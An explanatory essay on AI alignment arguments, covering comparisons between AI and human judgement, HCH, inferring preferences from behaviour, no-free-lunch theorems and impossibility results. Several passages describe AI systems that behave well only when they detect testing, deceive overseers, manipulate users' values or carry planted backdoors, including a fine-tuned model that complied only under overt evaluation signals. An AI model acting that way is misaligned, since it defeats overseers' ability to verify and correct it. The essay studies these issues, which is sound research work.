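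Future AI systems may resemble people less than today's language models do. *Foom & Doom 2* attributes the helpfulness and honesty of today's models largely to imitation of what people write. It predicts that future systems will get their abilities from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, and that they will treat people as a resource to manipulate and exploit. It also holds that brains learn by reinforcement, so a builder can ask why most people don't treat one another that way. The builder would have to find the reason and reproduce it in the AI before claiming that the AI is like a person.

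Resembling people has drawbacks as well as benefits. *Constitutional AI Alignment* argues that a model that learned its behaviour from humans does not behave well by default. Such a model has learned from liars and flatterers as well as from honest people.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that people are neglected evidence about alignment, since they are the only general intelligences anyone can study, and most of them grow up caring about things in the world around them. How strong this evidence is depends on what counts as a person's training. If evolution was the training, it went wrong, since people don't try to reproduce as much as possible. Some researchers instead count only the experiences of a single lifetime, and on that view a kind adult is an example of training that went fairly well.

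Turner also replied to a failure story that breakers often tell, in which an AI learns a slightly wrong idea of kindness, and a search through a huge number of plans then finds a monstrous one that scores very highly for kindness. Such a search would probably also find plans that fool a kind person's idea of kindness. But kind people don't look for the situation most likely to fool them, and they would avoid it if they saw it coming. Turner concluded that an AI's values don't have to be right about every possible input, as long as the AI isn't searching for inputs on which they are wrong.

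That reply is a good defense of an AI that acts on its own values. It doesn't help the SmartVault's owners, because their system does search for whatever people will rate highly, including what they rate highly by mistake. Saying that a person would also believe the video just describes the failure again.

### One person's rare mistake, and a billion decisions

Even if an AI and a person make the same mistake at the same rate, the results may be very different. Suppose a person makes some grave mistake once in a million decisions. Someone who makes ten decisions a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years makes 100,000 in total, and has about a 10% chance of ever making the mistake. An equally reliable AI that makes a billion decisions will make the mistake about 1,000 times.

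The builder can answer that it would take 10,000 people to make a billion decisions in their careers, and that they would also make about 1,000 mistakes between them. This is correct, so the number of decisions alone doesn't count against the AI. But people differ, and their mistakes usually come at different times, whereas identical copies of a model tend to respond identically to the same situation. Suppose that the billion decisions arise from 100,000 situations, and that 10,000 decision-makers face each of them:

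| | 10,000 people who err independently | 10,000 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one mistake | Almost 100% | About 10% |
| Largest number who err in the same situation | Almost always two | All 10,000, if any do |

If the mistake is to let a stranger take control of a power station, the human overseers will lose about 1,000 stations, almost all at different times, so their colleagues will have time to learn from the early losses. The AI copies will probably lose none, but they have a 10% chance of losing 10,000 at once. An attacker who finds a situation that fools one copy can also use it against all the others.

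Real cases fall between the two columns. People who read the same newspapers and fear the same enemies make some of the same mistakes, and copies of a model seldom see exactly the same input, so their mistakes can differ. A builder could move an AI towards the left-hand column by using several models with different training, but only if their weaknesses also differ.

An error rate as low as one in a million is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that an error is no more common than that, testers would have to watch about three million decisions without seeing it, as many as 30 people make in their careers. There is no better way to check a person's error rate. If ARC succeeds in estimating rare failures by analysing the model itself, a builder could one day justify claims about an AI's rare mistakes that no employer could justify about an employee's mistakes.

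An AI can also be as safe as a person and still not be safe enough, since people often aren't safe enough themselves. According to Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), about one commercial flight in 16 million now ends in a fatal accident. A mistake that killed passengers once in a million flights would be 16 times as common. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100. Planes had human pilots throughout, so the improvement cannot have come from making the pilot as good as a person. When investigators find that any pilot would have crashed in the same cockpit, they recommend changing the cockpit.

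Windows on Theory points out that AI develops quickly, and AI systems communicate and decide quickly, while institutions adapt slowly. It concludes that we cannot rely on existing institutions alone to make AI safe by default. A builder who uses a human professional as the benchmark has to consider whether the licences, inspections and courts that govern the professional would also apply to the AI.

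### People outside the conditions they know

In two December 2018 posts, which open the forum collection *Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai argued that human judgement may be reliable only in familiar conditions. Machine learning systems often fail when conditions differ from their training, and someone who searches for inputs that fool them can usually find some. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. He warned designers against assuming that people are safe and then trying to prove that an AI remains safe when added to a team of people.

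Dai had earlier thought people had something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning made him more pessimistic. He came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, surrounded by many in which they behave badly.

He gave an example that nobody's upbringing prepares them for. Suppose a game on a very powerful computer accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it wrong to shut the game down? Would saving it first help if nobody plans to resume it? Does it matter if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Leaving the game running could also be a mistake, because if shutting it down isn't wrong, the computer could be used to create something more valuable.

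Other researchers thought the comparison with machine learning was too harsh. One pointed out that people can reason explicitly and notice when a problem is beyond them. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments far from the one in which people evolved, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to one it has seen. Dai replied that careful reasoning may eventually reach the right answer but is often wrong in the meantime, and that some wrong arguments may be extremely persuasive.

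Another participant trusted instinct more than reasoning, because if a grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, the instinct that this is wrong stops someone from acting on it. Dai came to see instinct and reasoning as checks on each other, but noted that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want. He suggested that cults and Nazism show how other people can exploit this, and doubted that the checks would hold against something that optimises much harder than people.

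If Dai is right, the builder's argument uses the word "person" in two senses. When the builder says that the objection applies equally to a person, that person has the AI's speed, many copies and power. But the people whose judgement others accept as a standard are ordinary people, who work slowly, usually have colleagues who can overrule them, and eventually retire. A critic of iterated amplification similarly argued that AI systems may be aligned in some circumstances and at some levels of power but not at others.

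The builder could repair the argument by limiting the AI to the conditions under which people trust one another, such as by letting it make only reversible decisions. The comparison would then support a much narrower claim.

Dai's other worry was that people would use AI systems to change one another's values on purpose. Suppose an attacker tells an AI to keep writing to someone until they adopt an ideology and spread it. The AI can easily measure its success by checking whether the target believes the ideology. An AI defending the target has a harder job because it must distinguish manipulation from good arguments. It could block every message, but then the target would never learn anything from anyone else. That would suit someone already certain of their values, so Dai expected fanatics to be easier to defend than people with doubts. A human adviser would be no better than the AI at defending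 the target, which makes finding a better defence more urgent.

### What human judgement is the standard for

Treating human judgement as the standard can mean that people's values define a good outcome, or that people's reliability defines an acceptable error rate. Aviation is a reason to doubt the claim about reliability, but the claim about values is harder to deny. One participant asked Dai how people's values could be wrong, or out of line with themselves, if those values define what is good.

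Dai replied that a person's values probably make sense only in a small region of possibilities and are more or less random elsewhere, and that it doesn't seem right to treat the random part as what the person really wants. On this view, a breaker can't appeal to human judgement to show that a proposal fails in some situations, because human judgement doesn't settle what should happen in them.

A breaker who says that an AI corrupted its user's values has to say by what standard the new values are worse. As another researcher observed, a change that is corruption under one ethical system can be an improvement under another. Many stories of this kind would therefore fail ARC's requirement that a counterexample be unambiguously wrong. The breaker does better to describe an outcome that the user would have recognised as bad beforehand. For example, the user might ask an AI to choose the most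 enjoyable game it can find and then neglect their children to play it.

Another question is whose judgement to accept. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, write that it is far from obvious that AI systems should be aligned with human preferences, and point out that some people are sociopaths or sadists. The usual reply is that such people would want better things after enough reflection. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, doubts this for malevolent people and ideological fanatics. Some fanatics might decide that giving up their beliefs would be the greatest possible evil, and use AI to make the world fit those beliefs.

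The builder still has a strong reply, which is that critics have no standard other than human judgement. When Dale and Saad count sadism against human preferences, they rely on a human judgement that sadism is bad. Christiano and colleagues also rely on human judgement when they decide that a reporter has plainly given a wrong answer. The most defensible form of the premise is therefore that the standard is human judgement at its best, from somebody who has had time, information and good advice. Christiano has tried to define this precisely.

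### A person who can consult copies without limit

Christiano introduced HCH in 2016 as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. HCH is a person who can consult copies of themselves without end. Christiano called the person Hugh and gave him a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine himself.

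The builder could argue that an AI is good enough if it answers as HCH would. By that standard, a breaker who describes a question that HCH would get wrong has found a flaw in human judgement at its best rather than in the AI.

No one could build an infinite tree of people, so a real version would use a trained predictor in place of each copy. That version cannot be more capable than the predictor, and Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable. He also thought that a Hugh who is wary of strange ideas would be more likely to produce answers that reflect his real interests, but would be less capable.

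Critics have also questioned the ideal version. One wrote that HCH is an agent, not a tool, because Hugh is an agent. If the imitation is perfect, HCH will lie, manipulate people or refuse to answer in exactly the cases where Hugh would with godlike computing power and time to think. For example, if Hugh is an honest man who would deceive a government to prevent a war, HCH would deceive it too, and HCH's users might never find out.

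One researcher also saw no reason at all to expect HCH to be equivalent to one person thinking for a very long time. A defender answered that the case for safety doesn't require literal equivalence, only something like the claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could match an expert.

The most worrying possibility is that a set of ideas with something like aims of its own takes over the tree, even if every person in it means well. Ideas compete for the copies' attention, and those that spread most need not be true or good. In a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people, this selection could be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans.

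Christiano's response is to have HCH check its own reasoning. Before HCH returns an answer, a filter finds the best argument that the reasoning behind it is suspect. The filter then asks three times whether to reject the answer given that argument, and the copies it consults pass through the same filter. Christiano hopes that any ideas that can subvert the system must in some sense contain the knowledge of how to do so. If the filter knows everything those ideas "know", it will recognise the attempt. He calls this property universality, and has not shown that HCH has it.

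Suppose one answer in a million goes bad by chance. A check takes more thinking than the answer did, say ten times as much, so it might go bad ten times as often, or once in 100,000. A bad answer gets through the filter only if at least two of the three checks also go bad. If the checks go bad independently, the probability of that is about 3 in 10 billion. Over a billion questions, the filter would then reduce the expected number of bad answers from 1,000 to less than one.

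Now suppose an argument persuades Hugh nine times out of ten. Repeating the check no longer helps, since the chance that at least two of the three checks fail is about 97%, compared with 90% for a single check. The copies all share Hugh's blind spots, just as the copies of a model at the power stations share theirs. Christiano's older idea for this harder case is to let each copy see only a restricted set of inputs on which people are secure, which would probably make the system less capable.

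Some researchers think this picture of deceptive inputs is misleading. Finding an input that fools a particular person takes a search, and if nothing in HCH is searching, such an input may never turn up. They worry more about patterns of thought that reinforce themselves, as when a conspiracy theorist takes attempts to refute the theory as evidence for it. These patterns can arise without an adversary, but changing how the copies of the human work together might remove them.

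Dai proposed a different use for idealised people. He imagined an emulation, a complete simulation of somebody's brain, living with other emulations in a familiar and supportive virtual environment. Working out their conclusions would take too much computation, so the AI would take whatever they would conclude as its ultimate goal and, in the meantime, learn from real people as the best available evidence of that goal. If powerful AI systems later corrupted the real people, the AI could stop learning from them and work out its goal directly.

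One critic would trust real people in a difficult situation more than idealised ones who think about it from a safe distance. Christiano answered that idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views. But someone deciding whether real people should endure torture might learn something important by enduring it, and would have good reason to refuse. Participants also suggested that emulated people might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and act on that belief, or might look after themselves at the expense of the people they were supposed to represent. So even an emulated person in ideal conditions might not be safe, and nobody has an emulation to observe. A builder who says that an AI is as safe as an emulated human is therefore comparing it with something whose safety is also unknown.

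### What follows when the flaw is shared

Suppose that for some objection the builder has shown that a person in the same position would fail just as often, in the same way. The conclusion that the objection cannot disqualify the proposal still depends on what the proposal promises. A builder might promise only this:

*For every world w in W, model M fails no more often than person H would in the same position.*

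If a proposal promises that the model *M* will do at least as well as the human overseer *H*, a flaw that both share does not refute it. A counterexample must be a case that *H* would handle better. But if the proposal promises that *M* will not fail, the flaw refutes it whether or not *H* shares it.

Developers also don't always have to choose between *M* and *H*. They might have another design without the flaw, or they might divide the job so that no human or AI has to do the dangerous part. Dai saw AI as an opportunity to correct human weaknesses, for example by transferring power from people who are probably unsafe to systems designed from the start to be safe. An objection that applies to both people and one AI design can therefore still be a good reason to prefer another design.

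The role people play in the proposal also matters. In iterated amplification, Christiano distinguishes the people who provide the training, as an engineer at Google might, from those who use the finished system, as a visitor to Google's website does. The trainers' weaknesses are weaknesses of the training method. If a persuasive lie would fool them, a system that learns to tell persuasive lies will get good marks, and the builder can't defend the proposal by saying that anyone would have believed the lie. Christiano expects that most of the trainers' weaknesses cannot be removed, so he wants a method that works despite them. Debate depends on its human judges in the same way.

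Users' weaknesses are different, because developers can't replace users with wiser people. An AI that helps a foolish person may do foolish things, as would a loyal human assistant. Christiano thinks the remedies lie partly outside the training method. Researchers could learn more about the pressures that corrupt people's values, and companies could choose safer default settings for technologies that might manipulate their users. He expects AI systems to do most of this work eventually, but warns that a lot of damage could happen before they can. One researcher thought people who improve safety step by step, as AI becomes more capable, could leave the problem for later. Dai agreed this was reasonable, provided they acknowledge the problem.

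Dai doubted that being much cleverer than its user would be enough to keep an AI from corrupting the user's values, even if, as the builder might hope, the AI shared the user's wish to avoid this. The AI may face many choices on which it doesn't know what its user would want, and may not know how to ask without influencing the answer. A very cautious AI will do little or choose badly, and a less cautious one may corrupt the user while trying hard not to. A human adviser faces the same difficulty, but usually handles only a few questions a week and has time to notice if the client starts agreeing with everything.

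## Objections that would defeat every proposal

Some objections apply to every possible alignment method. A breaker might argue that nobody can learn what people want by watching them, that no training method is reliable outside its training data, or that a clever system could pass any test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), for example, argues that alignment can't be solved. Revising the method can't answer a universal objection, so builders usually attack the argument itself, often by saying that it proves too much.

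### Arguments that prove too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning also leads to a conclusion that everybody knows is false. The LessWrong page *proving too much* gives the example of someone who says you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, you couldn't disbelieve in Bigfoot. In an older example, Anselm argued that God exists because God is the greatest conceivable being and existing is greater than not existing. The monk Gaunilo replied that, if this reasoning were sound, it would also prove that the greatest conceivable island exists (Speaks 2005, *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*).

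*Proving Too Much* (Alexander 2013) distinguishes the fallacy of making an argument that proves too much from the technique of pointing it out. The technique works because if the premises imply both the desired conclusion and a false one, at least one premise must be false. It doesn't identify which premise is false, and the desired conclusion may still be true, just as God may exist even if Anselm's proof fails.

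The reply that an objection proves too much also needs a conclusion that both sides recognise as false. If a breaker argues that nobody can align a superhuman AI, the builder cannot cite an aligned one as a counterexample, because nobody has built a superhuman AI. The builder has to cite a lesser success, such as networks that learn from examples or people who understand one another, and the breaker can then look for a difference between that success and the superhuman case. Belrose and Pope used the reply against the counting argument, citing networks that generalise, and Carlsmith answered that a schemer differs from a network that memorises.

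### What behaviour reveals about preferences

One approach to alignment is to have an AI observe people, work out what they want, and help them get it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a problem with this. They describe a person using two functions. The reward function *R* scores each action in each situation, and the planner *p* turns any reward function into behaviour, mistakes and biases included. If π is what the person would do in every situation, then

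*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the AI knows the human's policy π perfectly, so watching for longer would not help it. It still has to work out the human's reward function *R* and the planner *p* that turns *R* into π. Any reward function fits the behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π.

Suppose a man eats too much cake at every party and regrets it the next day. All these pairs predict his behaviour perfectly:

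| Pair | Planner | Reward | What an AI acting on the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Pursues the reward but gives in to temptation | Health and enjoyment | Help him eat less cake |
| Indifferent | Carries out a fixed list of actions, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything, since every outcome scores the same |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for doing what he does anyway | Keep him doing exactly what he does now |
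| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus one point for doing what he does anyway | Have him do anything except what he does now |
| Negated | Pursues the opposite of the reward but gives in to temptation | Illness and misery | Make him ill and miserable |

The middle three are "degenerate" pairs, which are easy to construct from the list of what the man does but give no useful information about what he wants.

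When many explanations fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They prove that, in any programming language that expresses a few basic operations briefly, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit, because a program for π needs only a short extra instruction to output one. The negated pair is about as simple as the reasonable one, since it only adds two minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

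The AI can't avoid the problem by playing safe. Suppose one of two actions is worth +1 and the other −1, but the AI doesn't know which. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average, so it loses 1 compared with the better action. That is half the largest possible loss, which is 2. An earlier theorem, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply, shows that whatever the AI does, some reward function makes it lose at least half as much as the worst possible choice would.

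"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues, but does not prove, that the reasonable pair of planner and reward function is more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People in different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and the same person may answer differently when the questions come in a different order. Nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from mistakes, although people have studied human rationality for thousands of years.

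A critic replied that this argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists look for initial conditions and laws that together produce the history of the universe. A degenerate alternative would start with nothing and have a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Yet many people believe that, with enough data, physicists could find the real laws by preferring simpler theories.

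The critic also found a gap in the argument. The reasonable pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour, so the reasonable pair could still be shorter than a degenerate one. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the man's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits, and a degenerate pair built from it takes 100 more. If the shortest program works by computing the reasonable pair, the reasonable pair is about 100 bits shorter than the degenerate one. If the reasonable pair takes 1,050,000 bits, it is 49,900 bits longer.

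One of the paper's authors answered that a physicist with unlimited data and computing power would have nothing left to do, whereas someone who could predict everything the man does would still have to decide which of his actions were mistakes. His behaviour doesn't contain the information needed to decide that. The author conceded that two extra bits would be enough to exclude the degenerate pairs, but slightly less degenerate pairs would then take their place. By the time someone had excluded those too, they would in effect have written out the reasonable pair by hand.

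The comparison with physics is weakest for the negated pair. Adding two minus signs that cancel to a physical theory doesn't change its predictions, so adopting the altered theory does no harm. An AI that adopts the negated pair also predicts the man's behaviour correctly, but it then tries to make him ill.

The builder can still point out that people work out one another's preferences every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to people too, so they conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hold that people do not learn these assumptions from observation. People can infer preferences without knowing how they do it, much as they can recognise a face without being able to write down the rules.

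The theorem therefore refutes a proposal to infer preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, but not one that adds normative assumptions. The builder of such a proposal still has to say what the assumptions are and how the AI will acquire them. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", and hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice.

### Learners averaged over every possible world

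A breaker may also cite the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. The usual interpretation is that no learning method is better than any other, averaged over all possible worlds. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains this with a bowl of oatmeal that may be tasty (T) or not (N). Each morning, a learner predicts whether today's bowl will be tasty from the earlier days' results. Over three days there are eight possible histories. The table counts the wrong predictions of two methods, one that always predicts T and one that predicts T on the first day and then predicts the previous day's result.

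| History | Errors if the learner always predicts T | Errors if it repeats the previous day |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Each of the 128 possible methods is right every time in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. Wolpert concluded that, after testing several models on fresh data, choosing the one that does worst is as well justified as choosing the one that does best.

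If the no free lunch theorems were a sound objection to alignment proposals, a builder could never have reason to expect an honest reporter, however good the training method, and nobody could expect a network to learn addition either. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the theorems imply that general learning is futile, "which contradicts our experience".

Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the fault to averaging over all histories with equal weight, which assumes that, whatever has happened so far, the next bowl is as likely to be tasty as not. Learning is impossible in such a world, so all methods do equally badly there. Wolpert argued that anyone who trusts a particular method must show that it suits the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must justify giving every history the same weight, and that he has not done so.

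A weaker no-free-lunch theorem does not average over situations. It shows that any fixed rule for turning data into predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, and no bias is best in every situation. This is a problem for the worst-case standard, because if a proposal had to work in every consistent world, no method that relies only on data could succeed. Christiano and colleagues avoid this only by excluding cases like the banana reporter.

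Conditional guarantees are still possible under the weaker theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take a set of candidate rules as input, along with the data. Theorists can then prove that such a method does about as well as the best rule in the set. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls this a "model-relative" justification and says that no inductive assumption has an absolute one. The theorem about imitating a demonstrator has this form, since it assumes that the candidates include a correct model. A builder who wants an honest reporter could likewise prove that training finds it whenever some stated condition holds, and then argue that the condition does hold.

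The success of ordinary learning is strong evidence that networks have a useful bias. But neither that success nor Belrose and Pope's point about economic value shows that the bias favours the direct translator.

### A system that would pass any test

Another universal objection holds that a dangerous system could behave well whenever somebody tests it. Passing the test would then prove nothing, however long the test was. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of this and states its assumptions:

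1. The testers observe the system in only a limited set of situations.
2. The system can respond to signs that it is being tested.
3. Among the systems that might have been trained, at least two behave identically in the tested situations and differently in others.

No test of behaviour in the observed situations can then distinguish the two. The proof is short and relies mostly on the third assumption.

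In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use have them. One agent always avoids the lava. Another has the goal of saving steps, so it takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Both pass every test, as does a third agent that has learned to steer by the guardrails and gets lost without them.

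To show that language models can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt did so indirectly. As with the sleeper agents, a researcher introduced this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows only that such models exist.

If a breaker goes further and says that nothing could ever be evidence of safety, the same argument would rule out any evidence that a pocket calculator is reliable. Nobody has tried every sum on one, and a dishonest manufacturer could build one that gets a single multiplication wrong. People trust calculators partly because engineers know how the circuits work. The breaker is leaving out this kind of evidence, which comes from inside the system. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem "conditional" and says that testers would need information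 beyond inputs and outputs to get around it.

The detector for quirky models used internal evidence of this kind. But nobody understands a large network as completely as engineers understand a calculator. Santos-Grueiro warns that researchers still don't know how to establish that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a superficial habit. The calculator example shows that tests are not the only possible evidence, but it doesn't show that researchers can already get the evidence they need from a network.

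A builder can also attack the second assumption by making tests look more like real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much this helps. Let *I* be the information that an observation gives the system about whether it is in a test, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), with tests and real use equally likely beforehand. Then the probability of any action can differ between tests and use by at most

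√(2*I*)

If *I* is 0.0002, the difference is at most two percentage points, so an action the system never takes in tests has a probability of at most 2% in use. To lower that limit to one in a million, the builder would have to reduce *I* to 5 × 10⁻¹³.

Disguising the tests would do little about the human simulator, because it fails only on plans that the testers can't judge, whether or not it can detect the tests.

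### Impossibility as a result

When Christiano has several stories about how particular algorithms fail and no new algorithm to try, he looks for a general story about why alignment might be impossible. He calls finding one a second kind of "victory condition". Such a story might show what makes the problem hard, or reveal an assumption that any successful method would need.

He is encouraged by theoretical computer science, where researchers often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. They still don't know whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (the P versus NP question), but even there they have proved results that explain why the question is so hard.

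Physicists have long experience with such results, which they call no-go theorems. According to nLab's *no-go theorem*, they usually depend on assumptions and so often reveal loopholes. But they can also mislead, and Dardashti (2021), in *No-go Theorems*, notes that they have stopped whole research programmes. In alignment, a sound theorem with no realistic loophole would be a reason to stop both building the systems it covers and looking for ways to align them.

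If unaligned AI could outcompete whatever aligned AI people build because it can pursue power more effectively, every proposal would fail, however well it controlled the system it was meant for. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption excludes this possibility. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that humans would then get what they want from at least 99% of the universe's resources. Jessica Taylor had argued for this by dividing the humans into 99 groups, each as effective at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI.

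The name comes from game theory. In some games, such as noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy to win. Both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

In one critic's counterexample to the assumption, players A and B each value winning at 3 and the destruction of both at 0. A values a win for B at 2, but B values a win for A at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise destroys both. B then has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

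B will press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing only 1.5. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering, so A surrenders. A could copy B's willingness to risk destruction, but A would rather see B win than take that risk. Taylor's argument assumes that one side's loss is always the other's gain, but in this game both can lose.

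Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Somebody would have to prevent these cases for the assumption to hold, but they do not show that it is useless.

### Results and overreaching arguments

A few questions help to distinguish an impossibility result from an argument that overreaches:

1. Would the same steps rule out something that people already do?
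2. Which premise would a builder have to escape, and could a real method escape it?
3. Does the argument say that every method fails, or only that no method handles every case?
4. Does it concern worlds like ours, or an average over all conceivable worlds?

The second law of thermodynamics does well on all four. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* cites it as a no-free-lunch result that does apply to the real universe, where it rules out perpetual motion. By contrast, no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but programmers can still choose programs that do, or limit how long a program may run.

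A recent result about AI systems that modify themselves depends on the third question. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) says that a developer can check a fixed system at a single moment, but that no algorithm can certify in advance that the system will still be safe after it next changes itself. This rules out an algorithm that judges every possible change correctly. Developers could instead allow only changes that come with a proof of safety, but they would then reject many safe changes that lack one, which might make the system too slow to compete. Similarly, the theorem in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) leaves open whether some rulebook could certify enough safe programs to be useful.

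The paper on self-modifying systems also argues that using one AI to supervise another doesn't help, because any adequate supervisor would itself be a general AI with the same problem. The debate theorems give a reason to doubt that the supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises. Under their conditions, a judge much weaker than the debaters can still reach the right answer.

Some impossibility results also show how a proposal could avoid them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that methods which weaken bad behaviour without removing it cannot guarantee safety against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training. A builder can look for a method that removes the behaviour completely, or promise less than a guarantee against every prompt.

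The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI will deceive any overseer is harder to judge. No existing system contradicts it, because nobody has built such an AI, and it leaves out what the overseer can see and how training produced the deceiver. The builder can't refute it by pointing to a success, and the breaker hasn't yet established it. To establish it, the breaker would have to describe a world in which no method could work.
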